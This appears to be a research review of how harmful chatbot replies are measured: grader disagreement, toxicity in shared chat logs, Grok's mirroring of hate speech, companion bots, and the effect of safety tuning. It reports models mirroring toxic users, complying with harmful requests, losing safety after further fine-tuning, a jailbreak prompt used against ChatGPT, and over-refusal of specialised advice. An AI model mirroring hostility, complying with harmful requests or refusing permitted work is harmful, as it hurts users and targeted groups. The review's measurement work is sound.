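Graders also agree more about some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models as judges. The models gave fairly similar verdicts on replies about violence and other obvious harms. But on questions about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most replies unsafe because it treated such advice as inappropriate for a model to give. The other judges mostly disagreed.

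They also disagreed about how harmful the questions were. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 81% of this group safe, while Gemma 3 27B labeled only 13% safe and put most of the rest in a middle category for questions with both good and bad uses. Changing the grader can therefore change which prompts are included in any measure that counts only harmful prompts, such as the conditional reduction rate.

Raw agreement can hide these problems when nearly every label is the same. If two graders each called a random 97% of replies safe, they would agree 94% of the time by chance. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, one judge, Command A, gave matching safety verdicts on the advice replies across six languages 98.7% of the time. After correction for chance, its agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

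A judge that grades one set of texts well may not do as well on another. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of a reply could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that scored well on ordinary harmful text could fall to near chance on replies to adversarial attacks.

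### Is a more graphic reply a more harmful one?

A grader that matched the annotators perfectly would still rate the account of how a thumbscrew works as more harmful than the sentence that prompted it, and advice on using restraints safely as more harmful than a list of restraints. Whether those ratings are right depends on what the grade is for.

There is a reasonable case for grading text on its content alone. Graphic descriptions can disturb people whatever their purpose, and a company running a chatbot for children might want to block even an accurate account of torture. Annotators can apply the rule without guessing who is reading or what they will do next. They can also grade prompts and replies by the same standard, which is necessary for comparing them.

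Most people who worry about chatbots amplifying harm are worried that somebody will get hurt, which is a reason to grade a text by what it enables. Training a model to produce text with lower severity grades could inadvertently teach it to leave out safety advice and sanitize history.

Consequences are hard to judge. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may have no idea whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. As a compromise, they counted a reply about weapons or hacking as harmful if it gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. They counted fake news as harmful only if the text could plausibly cause harm.

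The paired study graded the text, so its escalation rate is better evidence of how explicit or hostile the replies were than of how much danger they created.

A bigger gap in the study's scale is that none of its four categories is for dangerous instructions. Directions for hurting someone can count as violence or self-harm, but directions for breaking into a database, committing fraud or making drugs don't clearly fit any category. If a user politely asks for a phishing email and the model writes an effective one, the prompt and response could both score 0, and the exchange would be recorded as harmless preservation.

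This probably affected the test on public prompts. Of its 600 prompts, 350 came from sets that their creators considered unsafe or unsuitable to answer, but GPT-5 found harm in only about 285 of the 600. So at least about 65 of the 350 received a 0 in every category. Some of those may be grading mistakes, but the scale covers only four kinds of harm, so a prompt that was harmful in some other way would also receive a 0.

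### One label for the exchange or one for each side

Rao and colleagues label the prompt and the reply separately as harmful or harmless, across 13 kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and fraud. They also label whether the reply is a refusal, because a correct answer to a safe question and a needless refusal both count as harmless. These labels can show that a harmful prompt got a harmless reply, or the reverse, but not whether a reply is more harmful than an already harmful prompt.

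Ji and colleagues give one label to the question and answer together. An exchange is either safe or unsafe, and an unsafe one gets a severity level based on its possible effects:

- Minor harm has a limited effect, breaks no law, and leaves people able to deal with it themselves.
- Moderate harm may injure or even kill individuals and needs the authorities or professionals to step in.
- Severe harm targets groups and needs national or international resources for recovery.

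This comes closer to grading what a text enables, and its 19 categories include cybercrime, drugs and economic crime. The order of severity also differs. Detailed suicide instructions are near the top of Microsoft's scale, but here they would probably count as moderate because they endanger individuals.

The single label can't measure amplification, however, because the question has no grade of its own. In one example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The exchange is labeled unsafe, at the moderate level, if the answer explains how to use an intermediary, but safe if the answer warns against bribery and suggests a lawyer.

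Both datasets are public and large, so one could count how often harmful prompts in them lead to harmful replies. This is easy with WildGuard, which labels both prompts and replies. Its test set has 810 harmful prompts and 299 harmful replies, so at most 37% of the harmful prompts had a harmful reply. In the paired study, 12.8% did.

But the researchers largely determined that percentage. They sent each prompt to several models with an added line telling the model to comply or to refuse, because a grader needs many examples of both. They then filtered the results to keep the mix they wanted. If they had kept two refusals for every compliant answer instead of a roughly even split, the share of harmful replies would have fallen without any change in the models.

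PKU-SafeRLHF has a similar problem. Models wrote more than three quarters of its prompts and were instructed to produce harmful questions at each level of severity. The researchers deliberately avoided finished chat models and generated the answers with Llama base models they had trained on a general set of 52,000 instructions. They also selected answers that differed from one another. The dataset is useful for training safer models and graders, but it doesn't show how often a deployed chatbot gives a harmful answer.

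### The same answer for different readers

Some harm depends on who acts on the answer. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bad advice about debt would normally score 0 in all four of Microsoft's categories, so the study used a seven-point safety scale instead. OpenAI's o3 model rated each reply twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular person. Professionals wrote the profiles of these people, who ranged from financially secure and well supported to poor, ill or isolated.

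When graded without a user profile, the replies averaged about 5, or "safe". The same replies averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable people, and stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for the least vulnerable. A grader who saw only the text could not have detected these differences.

Users might solve part of this by describing their situation. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to the prompts and collected new replies. The rating for the most vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of around one point remained between the ratings with and without the full profile. The results were similar whether the facts were those professionals considered most important or those users said they were most likely to share, since the two lists were nearly the same.

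The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody checked o3's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers. The most vulnerable profiles also combined several serious risks by design, and a judge that has just read a list of someone's problems may rate any advice as dangerous. But whatever the exact scores, advice to cut spending and pay off a loan faster could be sensible for someone with savings and disastrous for someone who is already skipping meals.

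## Do chatbots mirror harmful language in everyday use?

On each of five major chatbot platforms, conversations with more toxic user messages tend to have more toxic replies. It is much less clear whether the replies are milder than the messages, because two common toxicity detectors give opposite results.

The evidence comes mainly from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude chose to share through public links. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for these links and gathered 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. They ran two detectors on the users' messages and the chatbots' replies. The first was Detoxify, a free classifier trained on labeled online comments. They counted any text that Detoxify scored above 0.1 out of 1 as toxic, which is a low threshold. The second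 was OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm, among other things.

| Platform | Conversations | Detoxify, user messages | Detoxify, replies | OpenAI, user messages | OpenAI, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 5.2% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
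| Gemini | 7,402 | 4.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 946 | 5.6% | 6.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| All | 142,808 | 4.1% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Detoxify flagged replies as toxic less than half as often as user messages, while OpenAI's tool flagged replies slightly more often than messages. For ChatGPT, which supplied 72% of the conversations, the message and reply rates on OpenAI's tool differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Grok had the largest rise, from 4.0% of messages to 6.3% of replies.

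Claude has the highest rate of flagged replies on Detoxify, but those replies came from only about 45 conversations (4.8% of its total), so a few long exchanges could account for much of that rate.

Counting conversations instead of individual messages reverses the result from OpenAI's tool. The tool flagged at least one user message in 6.8% of conversations and at least one reply in 5.8%. The flagged replies are therefore concentrated in fewer conversations, as would happen if a user asked for an explicit story once and then typed "continue" ten times.

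### How much the detectors overlap

On all five platforms, Detoxify flagged user messages more often than OpenAI's tool did, while OpenAI's tool flagged replies more often on every platform except Claude. Yan and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers are calibrated to different styles of writing. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because short, blunt user messages look more like the online comments Detoxify was trained on. The two sets of rates also cover different conversations, since Detoxify supports only some languages and so leaves out about 27% of the collection.

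An older set of logs, *WildChat*, shows how often the detectors agree about the same text. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats.

| WildChat | Detoxify | OpenAI | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
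| Replies | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

Both detectors flagged only about a third of the user messages that at least one of them flagged. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. Each detector therefore misses many toxic messages that the other catches, and the choice between them can easily determine the result of a comparison as close as 2.9% against 3.2%.

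According to both detectors, WildChat's replies were less toxic than its user messages over the whole period, but the replies were more toxic in April and May 2023. This reversed after June, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the change mainly to an update OpenAI made to its models that month.

The other large early collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a website where visitors could chat with 25 models and compare them. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool on a random sample of 1,000 of its conversations and found toxicity in 3.08% of user messages and 4.12% of replies. The difference could be due to chance because the sample is so small.

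Models also vary widely around the average. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) counts the conversations in which OpenAI's tool flagged user messages and those in which it flagged replies. For Vicuna-33B, an open model without safety tuning, it flagged user messages in 7,083 conversations and replies in 6,721. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety tuning, the counts were 831 and 53. For GPT-4 they were 368 and 109, so its ratio of flagged replies to flagged user messages was between those of the other two.

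But these models didn't have the same users. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) looked at 777,453 English conversations from the same collection. The share of opening messages flagged for harassment or hate, sent before the model had replied, ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% depending on the model. Some models attracted people who wanted something toxic. The same may be true of Grok in ShareChat, whose users sent flagged messages more often than ChatGPT's did.

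### The mirroring test

To test for mirroring, Yan and colleagues separately averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and the chatbot's replies in each conversation. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two averages within each platform. The correlation is 1 if ranking conversations by user toxicity gives the same order as ranking them by reply toxicity, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

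| Platform | Detoxify | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Gemini | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Claude | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Grok | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.45 | 0.45 |

These correlations are fairly strong and not due to chance, but they don't measure whether the replies were milder than the users' messages. On Detoxify, ChatGPT has the highest correlation in the table, even though its replies were toxic only about a third as often as its users' messages.

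Yan and colleagues conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies, but their test can't establish this because averaging over a conversation discards the order of the messages. The test therefore can't distinguish insults that provoke bad replies from insults that respond to them. Users do seem to react to models. Zeng and colleagues found hostile language in 3.16% of user messages that followed an apology from the model, compared with 1.66% of other user messages. The apology itself may not cause the hostility, since models often apologize after getting something wrong.

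The topic can also raise both scores. In a conversation about a murder trial, the user and the chatbot will both use violent words without either copying the other's tone.

Most conversations score close to zero, so the Spearman correlations, which are based on rankings, partly reflect tiny differences between harmless conversations. The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and gives more weight to extreme cases. It is only 0.30 for ChatGPT on Detoxify. But it is higher than the Spearman correlation in some cases, including Claude on OpenAI's tool, where it is 0.80, so tiny differences can't fully explain the correlations. The Detoxify test also seems to include conversations in languages that Detoxify doesn't support, where its scores may mean very little.

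According to the published rates, OpenAI's tool flagged user messages in 6.8% of conversations, model replies in 5.8%, and at least one of the two in 9.4%, so it must have flagged both in about 3.2%. In conversations with a flagged user message, it also flagged a reply about 47% of the time, compared with about 3% in other conversations. Harmful language from users and from the model clearly tends to occur in the same conversations, even when small differences between harmless conversations are not counted.

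By the same calculation, about 45% of the conversations with a flagged reply had no flagged user message. With Detoxify, the figure was about 30%. In some of these conversations, the chatbot may have added harmful content unasked, but in others the user probably requested it in wording too polite for the detector to flag.

"Mirroring" in the sense of a user and a chatbot insulting each other seems to be uncommon. Zeng and colleagues used a list of hostile phrases to find abuse aimed at the model, then checked a sample of messages that the list had missed but OpenAI's tool had flagged for harassment or hate. Only 8.1% of the sampled messages were aimed at the model. Most of the rest asked it to produce toxic content, such as racist jokes. A model that gives a toxic reply to such a request is following instructions, which is a different failure from returning a user's insults.

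### Grok's replies on X

Grok also answers in public when users of the social network X tag it in a post. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads containing these exchanges from March to October 2025. The toxicity classifier Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%.

That is about one fortieth of the rate for Grok in ShareChat, but the two figures aren't comparable because Migliarini and colleagues used cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the type of toxicity, while Yan and colleagues used 0.1. The study also gives no equivalent rate for users' posts, so it can't show whether Grok's replies were milder.

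Three annotators read all 366 replies and found that Grok was rarely toxic without prompting. Some users had asked it to play a character. One wanted a post about deadly floods in Nepal translated in the style of Snoop Dogg, with curse words. In other cases, Grok picked up the user's tone. After one user swore at it, Grok explained in equally foul language why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water. The explanation was factual, but most companies wouldn't want that tone.

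Migliarini and colleagues don't say how many replies had each cause. They looked for causes only among toxic replies, so the study doesn't show how often a hostile post got a calm answer. They did notice that Grok usually changed the subject or joked when people baited it.

The 0.09% figure is probably too low. The study covers July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported, yet it found no threats or attacks on people's identity. xAI, Grok's developer, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that it was working to remove the posts, and Migliarini and colleagues warn that they would have missed anything deleted before they collected it. They had also roughly halved their sampling rate in July.

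Unlike the logs, the July incident provides evidence about what causes mirroring. xAI tested parts of Grok's instructions to find which ones produced the bad replies. The lines it blamed included an instruction to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the response. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, this led Grok to reinforce hate speech that was already in the thread. This is xAI's account of its own failure, but it is plausible, and it suggests that an operator can cause mirroring with a single sentence.

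Instructions may also keep chatbots from mirroring harmful language. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers instructed chatbots to talk with people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit and encourage them to reflect. About 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, including swearing at the bot. The chatbots typically stayed calm, and many of the hostile users gave up and left.

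### Companion chatbots

Researchers have also studied mirroring in companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or romantic partner. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted conversations from more than 30,000 screenshots that people posted in 2022 and 2023 in Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. They matched each user message with the reply immediately after it, which tests mirroring better than averaging over a conversation.

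Replies partly mirrored the user's harmful language. When the user's score for sexual content on OpenAI's tool was 0.5 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, the reply scored about 0.10 higher on average. For harassment, the increase was about 0.06. Over whole conversations, users and chatbots had similar average scores for harassment, hate and sexual content, while the chatbots scored modestly lower for violence and self-harm. These chatbots therefore did little to reduce most kinds of harmful content, but they didn't clearly amplify it either.

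GPT-4.1 then classified the replies to the most extreme messages. By its labels, the chatbots played along with about 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassment, and rarely refused. These percentages are rough because its labels matched human ones only 61% of the time.

Chu and colleagues say users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts are less one-sided. In the opening turn, 827 users and 679 chatbots crossed the threshold for harassment. In each of the next three turns, more chatbots than users crossed it for the first time. People also tend to post screenshots that are funny or shocking, so ordinary conversations with these apps are probably much milder.

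### Why logs and test prompts give different rates

Most everyday messages are harmless. *Asking Grok* (2026), for example, examined 169,137 exchanges on X and found that people mostly wanted context or a fact checked. As with the hand-written prompts, the mix of harmless and harmful messages can determine whether chatbots seem to amplify or attenuate harm overall.

At ShareChat's rates on OpenAI's tool, 1,000 exchanges would include 29 flagged messages and 32 flagged replies. If 89% of the flagged messages got a clean reply, the same share of harmful prompts that got a milder reply in Hu and colleagues' study, about three of the flagged replies would follow flagged messages. The other 29 would follow unflagged messages, which is only 3% of the 971 unflagged messages. The model would seem to amplify harm slightly overall, even though it gave clean replies to nearly nine in ten harmful messages.

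The length of replies may also contribute. In ShareChat, replies averaged 1,115 tokens, compared with 135 for user messages. But length can't be decisive, because Detoxify still flagged replies less often than user messages.

Fiction probably matters more. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, 61.9% opened with a request for creative writing or help with writing, and sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. A one-line request for a sex scene can produce a page of explicit text. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing in WildChat, found that erotic and toxic content was still common after the dataset's creators tried to reduce it. Companies' own reports are little help, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports from two companies don't mention erotic content at all.

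A few users who send the same prompt many times can also shift the rates. Narotica, a prompt designed to get around ChatGPT's restrictions, appeared 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users. About 62% of the replies to it were flagged. Hand-written test sets that use each prompt once don't have this problem.

Finally, the rates depend on which conversations become public. WildChat required no account, and Zhao and colleagues think this anonymity attracted people who wanted toxic content. ShareChat contains only conversations that people were willing to publish, and they may have left out embarrassing ones. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 2.9% in ShareChat. Neither collection includes private conversations on ordinary accounts unless the user later shared them, and the rate in those conversations could fall outside that range.

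## Is safety tuning what lowers the harm?

Safety tuning probably lowers the harm in replies, but it isn't the only cause. In nearly every direct comparison, base models write more toxic text than their tuned versions. But chatbots from before modern safety tuning also gave mild replies to most toxic messages, and training a model only to follow instructions can make its output worse when a user asks for something offensive.

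Hu and colleagues found that 89.3% of harmful prompts got a milder reply, but they tested no base models. To measure what safety tuning contributed, we need to compare these replies with what the same model would have written without it.

### Chatbots before modern safety tuning

*Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) tested two older chatbots, a small version of BlenderBot and a larger bot called TwitterBot. Developers had trained both on Reddit conversations, then trained BlenderBot on dialogues meant to make it engaging and a good listener, and TwitterBot on tweets. Neither had anything like today's safety tuning.

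The researchers sent each bot a million comments from 4chan's politics board, a forum with a reputation for toxicity. They scored comments and replies with Perspective API and counted anything scoring 0.5 or above as toxic. The last row of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

| | BlenderBot | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment, toxic reply | 3.17% | 4.30% |
| Toxic comment, non-toxic reply | 24.98% | 23.87% |
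| Non-toxic comment, toxic reply | 5.21% | 2.68% |
| Non-toxic comment, non-toxic reply | 66.64% | 69.15% |
| Share of toxic comments that got a non-toxic reply | 88.7% | 84.7% |

BlenderBot's 88.7% is almost the same as the figure for GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 in Hu and colleagues' study. The match is a coincidence, since the prompts and grading differed, but BlenderBot's result shows that a system can get a high score without safety tuning. Its replies were generally mild, like those of the newer models. Only 8.4% of them were toxic, compared with 28% of the comments. With comments from four Reddit forums, BlenderBot gave non-toxic replies to 93% to 96% of the toxic ones.

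These bots weren't base models, so their training in polite conversation may partly explain their low toxicity scores. A bot that cheerfully agreed with a racist comment could also easily score as non-toxic.

### The sentence-continuation test

Base models don't reliably answer questions, so researchers usually test them by giving them the start of a text and scoring what they write next. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known version of this test. The researchers took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the researchers recorded whether at least one scored 0.5 or more for toxicity.

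GPT-3, then a base model, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance of a toxic continuation on each try would be enough to produce the 50% figure.

Gehman and colleagues also scored the human-written second halves of the sentences. The toxicity of the two halves was almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.08), because the toxic part of a sentence was usually in only one half. The way they chose the sentences probably lowered the correlation, since a sentence from the most toxic group with a non-toxic first half must have a toxic second half.

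The human-written second halves were also more toxic on average than the first halves (0.38 against 0.29), so a model that finished these sentences exactly as people had would seem to amplify toxicity.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* extended the test to 62 models and 17 languages, using the first half of each document as the prompt. It compared base models, instruction-tuned models and preference-tuned models, which are trained on choices between answers made by people or other models. The table gives the correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity.

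| Type of model | All prompts | Low-toxicity prompts | High-toxicity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.65 | – | – |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Preference-tuned | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The difference between 0.65 for base models and −0.08 for people is not good evidence that base models mirror toxicity far more than people do. The human figure comes from half-sentences of about 12 tokens, while these prompts averaged about 400. Documents also tend to stay on one subject. Llama Guard classified nearly all the unsafe English prompts as sexual content, and a pornographic page that is explicit in its first half will probably be explicit in its second.

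The toxicity of the output depends less on the toxicity of the prompt in tuned models than in base models. In a linear relationship, the prompt's toxicity accounts for about 42% of the variation in the continuations' toxicity for base models, 19% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for preference-tuned models. These percentages are the squared correlations.

The tuned models' output was milder on average, which a weaker correlation alone doesn't show. Base models averaged 0.281, and both groups of tuned models scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower, a moderate difference. Preference-tuned models were very slightly less toxic than instruction-tuned ones, even though they mirrored prompts more. Most of their extra mirroring was on low-toxicity prompts, where matching the prompt means writing something harmless.

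These averages can't show that tuning caused the difference, because the groups contain different models. The most toxic model in the study, a base model from the Pythia family, differs in much more than tuning from the least toxic, a chat version of Llama 2.

### The same model before and after tuning

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version removes many of those differences. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, did this for four small models from Meta and Google. They used 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 random ones from *RealToxicityPrompts* and 1,000 chosen for their severe toxicity. They ran a hate speech classifier on one short output per prompt.

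| Model | All prompts, base | All prompts, tuned | Severe prompts, base | Severe prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 10.4% | 1.1% |

Toxic outputs fell in all four pairs, by about a third to nine tenths. The result was weakest for Llama 2, whose tuned version did slightly worse than its base model on the random prompts. On 100 prompts about gender, toxic outputs rose from 7 to 15. Both differences could be due to chance.

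Even the base models' outputs were mostly non-toxic. The classifier flagged at most 15.2% of their outputs on the severe prompts. That rate is low partly because the classifier detects abuse aimed at groups such as women or religious minorities, so it can miss ordinary swearing and sexual content.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports a result in the same direction using Perspective API, but its percentages are far higher.

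| Model | Toxic prompts, base | Toxic prompts, tuned | Non-toxic prompts, base | Non-toxic prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 62.79% | 20.33% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 79.26% | 21.67% | 4.67% |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. The paper calls them average toxicity scores, but the one for the base Llama model on toxic prompts is higher than the model's expected maximum score of 0.84, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. They are more likely to be the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic output, as in the original sentence test. If so, they will be higher than a rate based on one output per prompt.

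The toxicity rate measured for Llama 3.1 8B, which is in both studies, depends heavily on the test method. Its tuned version has a rate of 4.1% in one study and 62.79% on toxic prompts in the other. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a rate of 39.5% on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups. Tuning helped in both comparisons with the base model, but none of these numbers is a general rate for the model.

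Hawkins and colleagues also found that the improvement was fragile. When they trained six tuned models further on ordinary instructions that weren't meant to contain anything toxic, the rate of toxic outputs rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of them. Gemma-2B went from 1.1% to 8.8%, above its base model's 5.0%. The exception was Llama 2, which had gained the least from its developer's tuning.

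This suggests that the developers' tuning had been reducing toxicity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) supports the same conclusion, describing how models comply more with dangerous requests after testers deliberately remove their safeguards.

### Following instructions and avoiding harm

A model can learn to follow instructions without learning to avoid harm, but the comparisons so far do not separate these two effects of tuning. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows the difference. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made it by training GPT-3 on answers people had written and then rewarding it for answers people preferred (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

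They gave both models 5,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with mild and toxic ones about equally represented. Each model completed the sentences with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average toxicity scores for the largest models:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
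| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, the tuning made essentially no difference. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 16% lower than GPT-3, and when told to be offensive, it scored 40% higher. The instructions had little effect on GPT-3, whose respectful and offensive scores differed by 0.052, compared with 0.204 for InstructGPT. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT wrote very toxic text even if the prompt was mild.

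So the tuning mainly made the model follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues link its tendency to answer harmful requests to their training data, which prioritized helpfulness to the user.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) provides more direct evidence that the goal of the training matters. It followed several models through training and scored their replies to 64 prompts designed to draw out harmful content. The model trained only to be helpful became more harmful during training, while three others, whose training also rewarded harmlessness, became less harmful. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were few prompts and the scores came from another model that predicted human ratings.

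A model can also write less toxic text and still help with harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the tuned Mistral model was less toxic than its base version. Yet *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that one tuned version of Mistral 7B complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests.

Later training for another purpose can undo some of the benefit of safety tuning. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. They told each model to continue toxic sentences and measured the average toxicity of the continuations, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

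| Training | Neutral instructions | Told not to be toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned only | 17.72 | 13.46 |
| Then trained on examples of reasoning | 41.93 | 40.89 |
| Then rewarded for good reasoning | 31.37 | 20.89 |
| Then trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model | 20.28 | 13.77 |

The models trained on examples of reasoning were more than twice as toxic as the instruction-tuned ones, and telling them not to be toxic hardly helped. The models that imitated a stronger one changed much less. All of these models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the biggest commercial models may behave differently.

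### Why tuned models might only look safer

Refusals get low toxicity scores. If a model declines to finish a racist sentence, its output is milder than the sentence, but the test doesn't show whether the model would write something milder if it continued. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) points out that evasive answers can have a similar advantage when harm is graded directly. Toxicity scores also can't distinguish a flat refusal from a safe completion, a helpful but limited answer that some newer training encourages.

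Complying with a harmful request doesn't always produce toxic text, either. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), two models complied with the same request for hate speech, but one response was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic.

The sentence test also uses chat models for a task they weren't built for. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* gave them half a document as a chat message, with no instruction to continue it. A model might reasonably comment on the text or ask what the user wants. Either response would probably be less toxic than a continuation, but the difference would come from the model treating the text as a message. Ouyang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving explicit instructions, and their results show how much the wording matters.

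A model can also score low on toxicity because it writes poorly. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, the smallest Bloomz model had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models, possibly because its continuations were short and poor. They averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5. Ouyang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 trained only on human-written answers was the least toxic of their models, but its text fit the prompts worst.

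In an extreme case, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful Hausa prompts before giving it any safety training in Hausa. The model had a 100% refusal rate, but a judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality. The model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. Tuning such a model could make it both more capable of harm and better at refusing properly.

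Nonsense answers can also make a model look more harmful than it is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and some then answered safety prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The measured effect of tuning can therefore be too large or too small, depending on how the grader treats nonsense.

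Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that small differences in how a reply begins can change whether a base model refuses or complies. A single harm rate for a base model may partly reflect how researchers set up the test, which matters when it is compared with a safety-tuned model's rate.

Developers can also reduce harm before tuning. Gehman and colleagues continued training GPT-2, an older base model, on non-toxic web text. The share of toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 88% to 59%. Training on toxic text instead raised it to 96%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, but 2.92% and 1.01% against two versions trained this way. Comparing a base model like that with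 its tuned version leaves out part of what the developer did to make it safer.

Finally, tuning usually changes many things at once, including the model's tone, answer length and ability to understand a request. Companies rarely publish enough about their training to separate these effects, so *Refuse without Refusal* concentrates on base models that its researchers could tune themselves.

A cleaner experiment would tune two copies of one base model on the same helpful answers, adding safety examples for only one copy. People would then grade the prompts and both sets of replies on the same severity scale. *Constitutional AI* comes close by comparing different training goals, but it scores how harmful the models are without measuring whether each reply is milder than its prompt.

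## Do tuned models refuse or give milder answers, and how severe are their failures?

Tuned models usually refuse harmful requests outright and rarely give just part of what the user asked for. Many refusals now include some safe help, which OpenAI has trained its newer models to provide. Those models' remaining failures also seem less severe, although one of the main figures supporting this could be misleading on its own.

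Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models gave everything the user asked for in 17% of cases, part of it in 4% and none of it in 77%. In the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request. Full answers were about four times as common as partial ones, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that replies milder than their prompts were nearly always graded safe.

Models refused 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialized advice on subjects such as medicine and law.

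About 39% of refusals included a real alternative, such as safe information on the same subject, and 55% offered to help with something else. But 23% gave no reason for refusing, compared with 92% for GPT-4o, an older model. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5.5 labeled the refusals, and its labels matched people's only 83% of the time on whether a refusal included a real alternative.

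### Refusal as a switch

Partial answers may be rare because developers have traditionally taught models when to refuse, not how much to hold back. Research on models' internals gives this idea some support.

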